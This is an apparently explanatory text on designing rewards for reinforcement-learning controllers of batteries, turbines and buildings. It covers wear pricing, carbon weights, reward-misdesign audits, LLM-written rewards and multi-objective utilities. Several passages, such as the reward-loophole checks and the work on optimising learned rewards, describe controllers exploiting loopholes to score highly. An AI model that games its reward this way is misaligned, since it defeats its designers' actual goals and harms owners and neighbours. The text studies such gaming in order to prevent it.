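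Xu and colleagues assign all the wear to discharging, so the battery has used up $\Phi(0.2) + \Phi(0.7)$ of its life, worth 274 euros. Treating the two discharges separately, as 40% and 50% deep, gives 210 euros. That is too low because the short recharge only interrupted the longer discharge from 90% to 20%. *Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms in Pay for Performance Settings* (2017), like other uses of the method, uses only the differences between turning points, so the battery's starting level does not affect the result.

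### Charging for wear hour by hour

Rainflow counting requires the whole record, but a reward function has to score each hour as it passes. Suppose a half-full battery sells 1 MWh and drops to 40%. This hour causes 5 euros of wear if the battery began discharging at 50%, but 47 euros if it has come down from 90% without recharging, because the sale then extends an already deep cycle. The charge level, price and action are the same in both cases, so a controller that observes only these cannot determine the reward, and the set-up is no longer a Markov decision process.

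Some ageing models give a result only for a whole period, which makes wear harder to put on the same scale as revenue and emissions. As *Deep reinforcement learning-based joint real-time energy scheduling for green buildings* explains, the reward then arrives late, and the cost of each action remains unknown.

The simplest fix is to charge a flat price per MWh, calculated by dividing the cost of wear in a past record by the energy moved. This price is accurate only while the battery keeps operating as it did in that record. Two better methods give the controller a little memory.

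Xu and colleagues divide the battery into imaginary slices by depth. With 16 slices, the first covers the shallowest sixteenth of the capacity, and each slice has its own price:

$$c_j = \frac{R}{\eta E}\, J \left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{j}{J}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{j-1}{J}\right)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the replacement cost, $E$ the capacity, $\eta$ the discharge efficiency and $J$ the number of slices. The controller tracks the energy in each slice and always empties the cheapest one first. A short recharge refills the shallow slices, so the next MWh is cheap, but once they are empty the battery draws on the deeper, more expensive ones again. The cost provably approaches the rainflow result as the slices get thinner. With 16 slices the remaining error was negligible.

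Kwon and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, instead add the last three turning points to what the controller observes. These are enough to apply the rainflow rule at each step. The charge for a step is then the increase in the cost of the current cycle:

$$h_t = \alpha e^{\beta |c_t + b_t - c^{\text{turn}}|} - \alpha e^{\beta |c_t - c^{\text{turn}}|}$$

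where $c_t$ is the charge level, $b_t$ the change in it, $c^{\text{turn}}$ the latest turning point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ constants for the type of battery. They trained one controller with this charge and another with a flat price, then tested both on 60 days of real prices and grid signals. Theirs earned the higher reward on 73% of the days, and on 82% when they doubled the cost of wear. The comparison favours it somewhat, since they scored both controllers with the wear model that only theirs had trained on.

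Under the exponential formula, a cycle of almost no depth still costs $\alpha$, so with the study's constants one full cycle is slightly cheaper than two half-depth cycles. Under the formula of Xu and colleagues, the full cycle costs twice as much as the two half-depth cycles combined. However, the step charges above add up to the cost of a cycle minus the fixed $\alpha$, which makes the two half-depth cycles cheaper again. A designer who uses this method should first find out whether the actual cells wear less under one full cycle or two half-depth cycles.

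Neither method includes ageing at rest. The home energy controller mentioned above adds a term for it that grows with the square root of time, then multiplies the total capacity loss by a price. Under this term, a new battery loses more capacity in a week than an old one, so the reward also depends on the battery's age. Another option is to train on a rough proxy for wear and count the real cycles afterwards. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* did this in a small artificial test, where the trained controllers caused less wear than simple rules, as measured by the rainflow count.

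### How accurate does the wear price have to be?

Xu and colleagues simulated a year of operation for a 12.5 MWh battery, using New England prices from 2015. The table shows their results for the market with five-minute prices.

| Wear in the objective | Revenue (thousand dollars) | Profit after wear (thousand dollars) | Battery life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 789 | −2,101 | 1.1 |
| One flat price | 304 | 223 | 8.2 |
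| 16 prices by depth | 372 | 276 | 8.0 |

Most of the gain comes from including any wear term at all. With the flat wear price, which charged every MWh as if it were part of a full cycle, the controller still earned four fifths of the best profit. The flat price did worse in the calmer day-ahead market, where the controller left the battery idle all year with it but earned 10,000 dollars with the 16 wear prices. These profits are upper bounds, because the simulated controller knew future market prices exactly.

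Replacement cost may not be the right basis for pricing wear. Holtorf and Shin count wear as lost future revenue, which they recalculate at 100 levels of health between a new battery and one at 80% of its capacity. Their benchmark strategies instead charged the same for every unit of lost capacity. They cite reports that the annual revenue of two-hour batteries has fallen by nearly half in Texas, California and Britain. If future revenue halves, so does the value of the battery's remaining life, even if a new battery costs as much as before. An owner who will not replace the battery should use this lower figure. In the invented cycle, it would cut the cost of wear from 40 euros to 20 and turn the loss of 2 euros into a gain of 18.

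### Engines and turbines

Engines and gas turbines wear with every hour of running and with every start, which heats the metal quickly and strains it. The owner pays for both at the next overhaul. Suppose an overhaul costs a million euros and is due after 20,000 hours, and the manufacturer counts each start as 20 hours of running. Wear then costs 50 euros per hour and 1,000 euros per start. A turbine that starts every evening and runs for four hours causes 1,200 euros of wear a day, including 1,000 from the start.

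Some maintenance schedules instead require an overhaul after 20,000 hours or 1,000 starts, whichever comes first. At four hours per start, this turbine reaches 1,000 starts after only 4,000 hours, so running it longer each evening does not bring the overhaul closer. Charging for hours as well as starts would therefore be a mistake.

Machine starts and running hours are easier to penalize in a reward than battery wear, because the controller only needs as input whether the machine is already running. Designers still leave them out. For example, the yacht controller of Löffler and colleagues selects which engines to use every five minutes, but its objective has no term for starts or running hours.

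### Which input matters most?

The table shows what the invented cycle earns, in euros per MWh delivered, at different carbon prices and wear costs.

| Carbon price (euros per tonne) | Wear 20 | Wear 40 | Wear 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.6 | 5.6 | −14.4 |
| 40 | 21.8 | 1.8 | −18.2 |
| 80 | 18.0 | −2.0 | −22.0 |
| 190 | 7.6 | −12.4 | −32.4 |

Halving the wear cost adds 20 euros to the result, while halving the carbon price from 80 to 40 adds less than 4. A 10% change in the evening electricity price shifts the result by 9 euros, compared with 4 for the wear cost and 0.8 for the carbon price. Better information about wear would still help most, because the owner can look up the evening price, while the cost of wear may be wrong by a factor of two or more.

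The carbon price has little effect here only because the cycle adds so little carbon. If the battery charged on wind power that would otherwise be wasted, each MWh delivered would save 0.35 tonnes, worth 28 euros at 80 euros a tonne. The cycle would then earn 33.6 euros after wear. The company should check its carbon intensity figures before debating whether to price carbon at 80 or 190 euros a tonne.

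### What published controllers include

*A Framework for Sustainable Energy Management Modelling in Hubs for Circularity* (Nielsen, Guericke and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 optimisation studies of local energy systems such as industrial parks. All but one included an economic term, and 17 included nothing else. Emissions appeared in 29 studies, 21 of which combined them only with an economic term. About two thirds of those 21 converted emissions into a cost, and the rest calculated a Pareto front.

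According to the review's tables, 35 of the systems could store electricity, but only four studies included a cost for battery wear. The review covers systems with several forms of energy, such as heat and gas, so the shares may differ for batteries that only trade electricity. Other designers include wear but leave out emissions. For example, in *A Novel Reinforcement Learning-Based Multi-Objective Energy Management System for Multi-Energy Microgrids*, Hosseini, García Triviño and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on operating cost, heating cost and storage wear.

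### The case against pricing everything

Once everything is in euros, enough revenue can outweigh any harm. A controller whose reward puts a price on soot from a backup generator will produce more soot whenever the electricity price is high enough, and the neighbours may object to having their health traded for money. Prices based on what people would pay also give less weight to those with little money, and a total does not show who gains and who loses. Nielsen and colleagues found that only one of the 52 studies in the review considered how to divide the shared benefits.

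A designer who avoids converting objectives into money still sets prices implicitly. Löffler and colleagues scaled energy cost, carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides to make them comparable, then weighted them. Suppose a battery's possible policies differ by up to 1,000 euros and 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day. Scaling both by those ranges and weighting them equally would price carbon dioxide at 500 euros a tonne, probably without anyone having chosen that figure. Leaving an objective out prices it at zero. If prices are stated in euros, the maintenance team or the neighbours can at least challenge them.

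This reply is convincing for wear, because the owner will have to pay for it, and reasonably convincing for carbon. It is weaker for harms that people would not accept at any price, which may need a limit instead of a weight. It is also weaker for things like noise, where no market exists and the designer has to ask people instead. It doesn't address who bears the cost, so the company should report tonnes of carbon and wear separately, as well as the total.

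People often don't need to agree on an exact price. With wear at 40 euros, the hypothetical battery cycle breaks even at a carbon price of 59 euros a tonne, so people who put the carbon price at 80 and people who put it at 190 can agree to leave the battery idle.

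## How can a designer check a reward before using it?

A reward function is a formula, so a designer can apply it to any recorded or imagined day before training a controller. The company can calculate the reward for a day of hard cycling and for a day of rest, then ask the owner and the maintenance team which day they prefer. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea into eight checks for self-driving cars, but the checks suit any reward. The battery examples in the table are invented.

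| Sign of trouble | Battery example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a behaviour instead of an outcome | A bonus for every hour the battery is full | Fault |
| People rank two runs the other way round | A ruinous day outscores a day of rest | Fault |
| Wrong tolerance of risk | The reward accepts a destroyed battery every few days | Fault |
| A loophole that the controller learns to use | The battery charges and discharges all day to collect a bonus | Fault |
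| Missing objective | No term for noise | Warning |
| Two terms for one outcome | Carbon counts in the electricity price and again separately | Warning |
| Tuning by trial and error | Engineers change the weights until the battery behaves sensibly | Warning |
| Incomplete description | No record of the discount factor or the length of a step | Warning |

### Comparing whole days

The ranking check takes two trajectories, which are complete records of a run, such as everything the battery did in one day. If people agree that trajectory A is worse than trajectory B, A must also have the lower return:

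$$\tau_A \prec \tau_B \iff G(\tau_A) < G(\tau_B)$$

Here $\tau_A \prec \tau_B$ means that people prefer B to A. Most people find it hard to score a day but easy to say which of two days was better. If the reward ranks even one pair in the wrong order, it has a flaw.

The designer has to choose the pairs carefully. Any reward that rises with revenue and falls with wear will rank the middle policy's day (400 euros, 6 units of wear) above a day with 300 euros and 7 units, so this pair can only catch a gross error. In a better pair, both days earn the same revenue and move the same energy, but one day uses one full cycle and the other uses two half-depth cycles. By the formula of Xu and colleagues, the full cycle causes twice as much wear as the two half-depth cycles, so the maintenance team prefers the second day. A reward with a flat price per MWh scores the two days equally, so the designer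 can see that it is a poor proxy before it causes any damage.

A designer can test the weight on wear by comparing a day of hard cycling with a day of rest. If everyone agrees that a unit of wear costs 120 euros, the day of rest is better by 200 euros, but a reward with a weight of 50 ranks hard cycling higher by 500. If the owner and the maintenance team disagree about the cost, the designer has no agreed ranking to check the reward against.

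Knox and colleagues show how a sensible-looking term can fail. Suppose a reward for a self-driving taxi counts the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway then scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though passengers would much prefer the second.

### How much risk does the reward accept?

Some choices are gambles, in which the controller can do nothing, or act and risk a disaster. Call the disaster A, doing nothing B and success C. The reward is indifferent between acting and doing nothing when the probability of success $p$ satisfies

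$$G(\tau_B) = p\,G(\tau_C) + (1-p)\,G(\tau_A)$$

Suppose the battery's reward is 500 for a day of hard cycling, 0 for a day of rest and −5,000 for a day on which the cells overheat and destroy the battery. If $p$ is the probability that a day of hard cycling ends safely, cycling and resting are equally good when $500p = 5{,}000(1-p)$, so $p = 10/11$. Under this reward, hard cycling is worthwhile as long as it destroys the battery less than one day in eleven. A penalty of a million euros, the cost of a new battery, would require about 2,000 good days per failure, or five and a half years. The neighbours would want a much stricter standard, because a battery fire can also hurt people, which the replacement cost doesn't cover.

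The same check works when no chance is involved. At a weight of 50, a day that causes 10 units of wear breaks even if it earns 500 euros. The company can ask the maintenance team how much such a day would have to earn to be worth it. If they say 1,200 euros, the weight should be 120.

### The audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten in detail, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them. For nine of the ten, they could compare a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher score.

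The risk check was worse. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, by a rough estimate from accident statistics. Even the strictest reward would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

A low crash penalty can be justified early in training, when the controller crashes constantly and a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, provided they write down the true reward separately. Of the papers they examined in detail, eight rewarded behaviour such as keeping to the centre of the lane, and none of those eight described keeping the true reward separate from the one used in training.

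Thirteen of the 19 papers contained rewards for behaviour. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. These figures describe research from that period, not cars on the road today.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. *Simulation Studies on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Control with Human Interaction* (2021) reports that this was also the usual practice in building control. The reward in that study deducts 200 points when a room is below 20 °C or above 30 °C, so a room at 31 °C gets the same deduction as one at 40 °C.

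Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested the effects of this practice. In their task, a simulated creature moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The reward has four values, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

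In a study by Booth and colleagues, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. They tried about four rewards on average. Of the 22 who tried several and whose final reward was correct in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that a reward they had tried and dropped did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031.

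This definition is broad. The participants could earn a bonus for the performance of their own combination of reward and algorithm, so it made sense for them to tune one to the other. But a computer experiment also suggests that how well a reward works depends on the training settings. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well the creature did after training, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

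For the battery company, this is one more reason to check the reward again after an upgrade. The weights also lose their meaning when engineers change them to make up for poor training. Suppose a unit of wear costs 80 euros, but the controller sits idle at that weight because it was trained badly, so an engineer lowers the weight to 40. The new weight no longer reflects the cost of wear, so nobody should use it to decide how hard to run the battery.

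Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward that was wrong in at least one layout, so even a perfect algorithm would have learned the wrong behaviour. The main cause was that they rated how good each situation was and forgot that rewards add up over time. For example, one participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under this reward was to stand at the water and drink forever. A battery designer would make the same mistake by paying 50 euros for every hour the battery is full. The controller would then get 1,200 euros for keeping the battery full all day, more than the 1,000 it could earn by cycling it hard.

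Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. There is a safe way to add such help, known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, such as 50 euros for each MWh in store, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. The controller gets a bonus when it charges and pays it back when it discharges. Over a long run almost everything cancels:

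$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The remainder depends only on the starting state, so it cannot change which policy is best. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ranking of all runs is guaranteed to stay the same only if the runs start from the same state or the same mix of states.

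### A score for agreement

Muslimani and colleagues also turned the ranking check into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, the designer ranks the same set by return, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

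In their example, a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten therefore averages 4, which beats staying parked. A person would rather leave that car parked, but ranks the other five pairs as the reward does. The coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. It counts every pair equally, however much is at stake, so it may look respectable even though the reward's one error would put a dangerous car on the road.

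The battery example shows the same weakness. Suppose people count each unit of wear as a loss of 120 euros. They rank four days, one under each of the three policies from the first table and a poor day with 300 euros of revenue and 7 units of wear. They put rest first, then hard cycling, then the middle policy, and the poor day last.

| Weight on wear (euros) | Ranking under the reward | Coefficient |
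|---|---|---|
| 50 | Hard, middle, rest, poor | 0.33 |
| 90 | Hard, rest, middle, poor | 0.67 |
| 110 | Rest, hard, middle, poor | 1.00 |

Raising the weight from 50 to 90 doubles the coefficient, but hard cycling is still the best policy. Any weight between 100 and 150 gives a coefficient of 1, so the company cannot establish from these four days that 120 is the right weight. It would need more days, with closer trade-offs between revenue and wear.

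Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, using the same grid of food and water. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and chose between two ready-made rewards at a time. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better controllers 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and a chart. With the rewards alone, more than half did no better than chance.

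The study provides weak evidence because it had only eleven participants and one toy problem, and the task was easier than real design. The "expert" ranking came from the task's true score, so it had none of the mistakes or disagreements found among real people. Participants did not have to write a reward, and the study did not count the time needed to rank the trajectories.

In a harder follow-up task, described in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander to match the preferences of a real person (one of the researchers). Landers trained with the rewards of the six practitioners who saw the coefficient reached the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who did not see it. The groups were tiny, and results varied widely within each. Practitioners who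 saw the coefficient still changed the weights 44 times on average. Landers trained with the simulator's standard reward reached the pad every time.

The number of comparisons needed depends on the task. In the grid, 12 varied trajectories gave almost the same coefficients as 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the coefficient to filter rewards for a racing game, where it predicted the better controller reliably only after about 100 comparisons.

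### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write a reward as program code from a text description. Eureka, a system from 2023, generates many candidate rewards, trains a controller with each, and keeps the reward whose controller scores highest on a separate measure of success. In *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization*, Tandon, Mishra and colleagues (2024) object that this measure can be as hard to design as the reward. Their system instead uses requirements and priorities supplied by clients, and drops candidate rewards whose controllers violate the requirements too often.

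Language models are good at searching for reward weights, but somebody has to state the requirements that the weights should meet. In *ERFSL*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with one weight wrong by a factor of 500, and the model needed an average of 5.2 rounds to meet the user's requirements. According to *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier account of the method, the model begins by choosing weights that bring all the terms to a similar size. These weights are a convenient starting point, but as with the scaled objectives above, they set trade-offs that nobody chose.

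Language models can also add terms that people left out. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) reports that a model extended a hand-written energy reward for drones serving devices on the ground. It added a score for staying near the centre of the devices, and energy use fell. The new term rewards a way of saving energy rather than a new objective. By the standards of Knox and colleagues, it needs the same scrutiny as any other reward for behaviour, since the centre may be the wrong position if one distant device needs most of the service.

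The most relevant test for buildings is *OccuReward*, in which Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write rewards for five simulated homes with batteries. The researchers estimated the comfort of four groups of occupants on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first two rounds they gave Gemini only energy goals, and elderly women scored 0.12. In the third round they also gave it each group's comfort score and an index of inequality between the groups. The elderly women's score rose to 0.80, and the other groups reached 1.00. The cost measure fell from 1.218 to 1.179, which was still above the 1.125 of a conventional rule-based controller.

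The improvement came from people, who noticed the missing objective and told the model about it. The researchers had fixed the weight on equality at zero in the first two rounds, so the model could not have used that term earlier. A ranking check would reveal a flaw in the inequality index, which is zero whether everyone is equally comfortable or equally uncomfortable.

The comfort scores are doubtful. In *PIRS*, Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) used the same simulated homes and substituted outdoor temperatures because, they explain, the simulator does not provide indoor ones. *OccuReward* does not explain where its temperatures came from. Judging a reward by one round of training is also risky, because a poor result after so little training may come from the algorithm rather than the reward. After one round of training in *PIRS*, a controller rewarded only for saving energy used 20% more electricity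 than simple rules did, while one with a hand-written reward for energy, comfort and the grid used 3% more.

Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, and today's models write much better code. But someone still has to tell them how much a unit of wear matters to the owner, or that the neighbours mind the noise. In the racing game of Ma and colleagues, all ten final controllers stayed within the limits on collisions and leaving the track when a person commented on each round, but only three of ten did when a language model wrote the comments.

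### What the checks cannot detect

People can judge a day only by what its description includes. If the company lists revenue, emissions and wear, nobody can mark a day down because the cooling fans kept the neighbours awake. A reward with no term for noise could therefore reach a coefficient of 1, and the controller could still make as much noise as the theorem on omitted attributes allows. The check for missing objectives is only a reminder for the designer to think of them.

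The checks also cover only the days that somebody compares, while training searches for days that score higher. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward learned from data can be accurate on average over that data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because training leads to situations that were rare in the data. A hand-written reward carries the same risk, since few designers would have thought to include a car that stops on the slip road in their comparisons.

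The company can reduce this risk by repeating the ranking with days the trained controller produced in simulation. When a simulated day looks odd, Knox and colleagues suggest scoring it again with the odd behaviour removed. If people prefer the corrected day but it scores lower, the controller has probably found a loophole. This check only helps with oddities that someone notices, in conditions the simulation includes.

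Finally, a ranking reflects the preferences of the people who made it. If the owner values wear at 50 euros a unit and the maintenance team values it at 120, a reward with a weight of 50 has a coefficient of 1 against the owner's ranking of the four days and 0.33 against the team's. The coefficients only measure agreement with each ranking, so the company has to decide separately whose ranking to use.

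## Can a weighted sum express every trade-off?

As mentioned at the start, no weight makes the invented battery's middle policy (400 euros a day at 6 units of wear) the best choice, although it is on the Pareto front. To see why, let $w$ be a number between 0 and 1 that says how much revenue counts, and score each policy by

$$w \times \frac{\text{revenue}}{100} - (1-w) \times \text{wear}$$

Dividing revenue by 100 puts both objectives on a scale from 0 to 10.

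| Policy | Score | At $w = 0.3$ | At $w = 0.5$ | At $w = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cycling | $20w - 10$ | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Middle | $10w - 6$ | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Gentle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle policy scores as well as the gentle policy only if $w$ is at least 0.6, and as well as hard cycling only if $w$ is at most 0.4, so no value of $w$ selects it. Raising $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the battery from complete rest directly to hard cycling.

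### A dent in the Pareto front

On a chart with wear along the bottom and revenue up the side, a straight line from the gentle policy to hard cycling passes through 600 euros at 6 units of wear. The middle policy earns only 400 euros at that wear, so it lies below the line. Maximizing a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler across the chart, at an angle set by the weight, until it touches the last policy. At no angle is the middle policy the last one touched. If it earned 700 euros, it would lie above the line, and any $w$ between about 0.47 and 0.57 would select it.

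Batteries often have no such dent. By the formula of Xu and colleagues, cycles half as deep cause about a quarter of the wear, so moderate use lies above the line. Dents are more likely where an action does a fixed amount of harm however long it lasts. The turbine described earlier wears as much in one start as in 20 hours of running, so a four-hour evening run causes 24 hours' worth of wear and a two-hour run causes 22. Halving the run halves the revenue but reduces the wear by only a twelfth, so the shorter run lies in a dent.

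### Alternating hard and gentle days

The company can also use its battery moderately by cycling it hard one day and resting it the next. This averages 500 euros and 5 units of wear a day, which is better than the middle policy on both objectives. By changing how often the battery rests, the company can reach any point on the straight line, so the dent no longer matters.

Weighted sums are therefore sufficient when people care only about long-run averages and the controller may mix policies, because any average result that no mix can improve on then gets the top score at some weight. However, at $w = 0.5$, hard cycling, resting and every mix of the two all score 0, so the weight does not determine how often the controller should rest, whereas a limit on average wear would.

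Revenue, emissions and wear mostly suit this treatment. The climate responds to total emissions, the battery's life depends on accumulated wear, and a company with savings can get through days of low revenue. But suppose the company has no savings and owes 300 euros in rent every evening, and the battery's warranty lapses if wear exceeds 8 units on any day. Alternating now fails every day, because hard cycling voids the warranty and resting leaves the rent unpaid. The middle policy meets both conditions every day. Noise raises the same problem, because a tolerable average does little to help a neighbour who lies awake every other night.

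### Utility of the average or average utility?

The two situations call for different criteria. Let $G$ be the list of returns from one run, such as a day's revenue and wear, and let $u$ be the utility function. The designer can maximise either

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[u(G)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs. The first is the utility of the average, which researchers call the scalarised expected return. The second is the average utility, or expected scalarised return. Vamplew and colleagues recommend the first where people care about the average outcome over many runs, and the second where they care about the outcome of each one.

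The table applies four utility functions to the battery. In the last two columns the company alternates between hard cycling and resting.

| Utility function | Hard day | Rest day | Middle day | Alternating: utility of the average | Alternating: average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, wear at 80 euros | 200 | 0 | −80 | 100 | 100 |
| Thresholds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 2,500 | 0 |
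| Chebyshev distance (lower is better) | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 10 |

The two criteria agree for the weighted sum, as Mertens and colleagues also found. For the other three functions, alternating is at least as good as the middle policy under one criterion and much worse under the other.

### Nonlinear utility functions

The threshold function scores a day 1 if it has at least 300 euros of revenue and at most 8 units of wear, and 0 otherwise. It suits the rent and the warranty but ignores everything else. A day with 300 euros and 7 units gets the same score as the middle policy's day, and a day with 299 euros gets the same score as a day with no revenue.

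A milder version combines a sum with a step. Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company that sells part of its output under contract. Its utility is the value of everything it mines, minus a fixed amount if it breaks the contract, made up of the contractual penalty and an estimate of the harm to its reputation. Because nobody knows the size of the reputational harm, they suggest training a set of policies for different values and letting the managers choose. They also propose $-|\omega - \text{total}|$, which falls once the total passes the target $\omega$, for controllers that should stop when they have enough.

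The product in the table is revenue × (10 − wear). It rewards balance, because a zero on either objective makes the whole score zero. However, the result depends on the level of wear that the designer scores as zero. With revenue × (20 − wear), hard cycling scores 10,000 and the middle policy only 5,600, so changing this level shifts the trade-off much as changing a weight would.

Chebyshev distance measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point, here 1,000 euros with no wear, and counts only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall:

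$$\max_i \; w_i\,|G_i - z_i|$$

where $z_i$ is the ideal value of objective $i$. With revenue again in hundreds of euros and equal weights, the middle policy is 6 short on both objectives, while hard cycling is 10 short on wear and resting is 10 short on revenue. With suitable weights this function can favour any policy on the Pareto front, including those in a dent. It takes no account of improvements elsewhere, though. A policy with 400 euros and 5 units of wear would still score 6.

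The designer still has to choose numbers for any of these functions. These are thresholds, zero points or ideals rather than the weight given to a unit of wear, and people may find them easier or harder to choose.

### What the controller has to remember

With a weighted sum, a controller can ignore past rewards when it makes a decision, because they add the same amount to every option. With the threshold function, the right decision at eight in the evening, with 2 MWh in store, depends on whether the controller has already earned 300 euros that day and how much wear it has caused.

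Vamplew and colleagues explain that returns then no longer add up step by step. This undermines the Bellman equation, which many learning algorithms rely on to calculate the value of a situation as the next reward plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. The usual fix is an augmented state, in which the controller observes its running totals as well as the charge, the price and the time. Each objective needs its own total, so the controller has many more situations to learn about.

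Potential-based shaping normally adds hints to a reward without changing which policy is best, because the added terms cancel when the rewards are summed. It may also change the best policy when a nonlinear function combines the objectives, since the function can magnify the added terms before they cancel. Vamplew and colleagues suggest treating the hints as a separate objective.

Random outcomes make it even harder to learn the right policy. Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, studied algorithms that estimate the value of each action, using a small task called Space Traders in which the aim was to maximise the utility of the average outcome. Adding statistics from earlier runs to the controller's observations improved on the standard method, but training still did not always produce the right policy. Learning whole sequences of actions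 as single choices found it reliably but would not scale to large problems. Ding attributes part of the difficulty to noise in the estimated values.

### Rewards after deployment

An ordinary controller needs rewards only during training, so the company can disconnect whatever calculates them once the policy is fixed. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that a controller whose policy depends on running totals of its rewards must keep receiving them for as long as it operates, even after it stops learning.

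Their example can be adapted to two villages that share a battery. The first 4 MWh goes to one of them at random, and the controller chooses which village gets the next 4 MWh. Utility is the amount the worse-off village receives. If the controller's input includes where the first delivery went, it sends the second to the other village, and utility is always 4. Otherwise it picks the wrong village half the time, which leaves the other with nothing, so utility averages 2.

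Some systems don't need running totals, for instance those where chance plays no part or the only reward comes at the very end. In a video game or an online market, the rewards remain available after training. They are harder to obtain in physical systems. Vamplew and Foale mention robots whose rewards in training come from thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors, which few customers will install. For the battery, revenue can be read from the meter, and an on-site computer can estimate wear from cycling by rainflow counting. A noise objective would need microphones at the neighbours' houses for as long as the battery runs.

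As a substitute they propose a reward model, which learns during training to predict the rewards from the situation and the action. It is fairly easy to build because the true rewards are available during training, but it can only predict averages. In the village example it would predict that each village had received 2 MWh after the first delivery, which never happens, and average utility would fall to 2 again. If a scheme that always gives each village 3 MWh were available, it would now be the best policy, although it was worse when the controller could see the deliveries. A company that knows the rewards will be missing later should therefore train the controller with the reward model from the start.

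### A test of three methods

Being able to express a policy does not guarantee that training will find it. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (multi-objective reinforcement learning), Shah and Jeewa (2025) compared a weighted sum, Chebyshev distance and Pareto Q-learning, which learns many undominated policies at once without weights. In their first task, a submarine collects treasure. More distant treasures are worth more, but each step subtracts a point. The task has ten undominated policies, one for each treasure, and the Pareto front is concave throughout, so all but the two at its ends lie in a dent. They trained the weighted-sum and Chebyshev methods at 11 different weightings and averaged the results of ten trials.

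| Method | Undominated policies found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev distance | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |
| Complete front | 10 | 801.8 |

The weighted sum found only the two extreme policies out of ten, as the theory predicts. Success is usually measured by hypervolume, the size of the region between the policies found and a fixed bad result. Those two policies reached 97% of the possible hypervolume, so hypervolume is a poor measure of how much choice the decision makers will have.

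Chebyshev distance can in principle select all ten policies, but the algorithm using it found only three. One likely reason is that the algorithm applied the formula at each step to expected future rewards, without the running totals that a nonlinear function needs.

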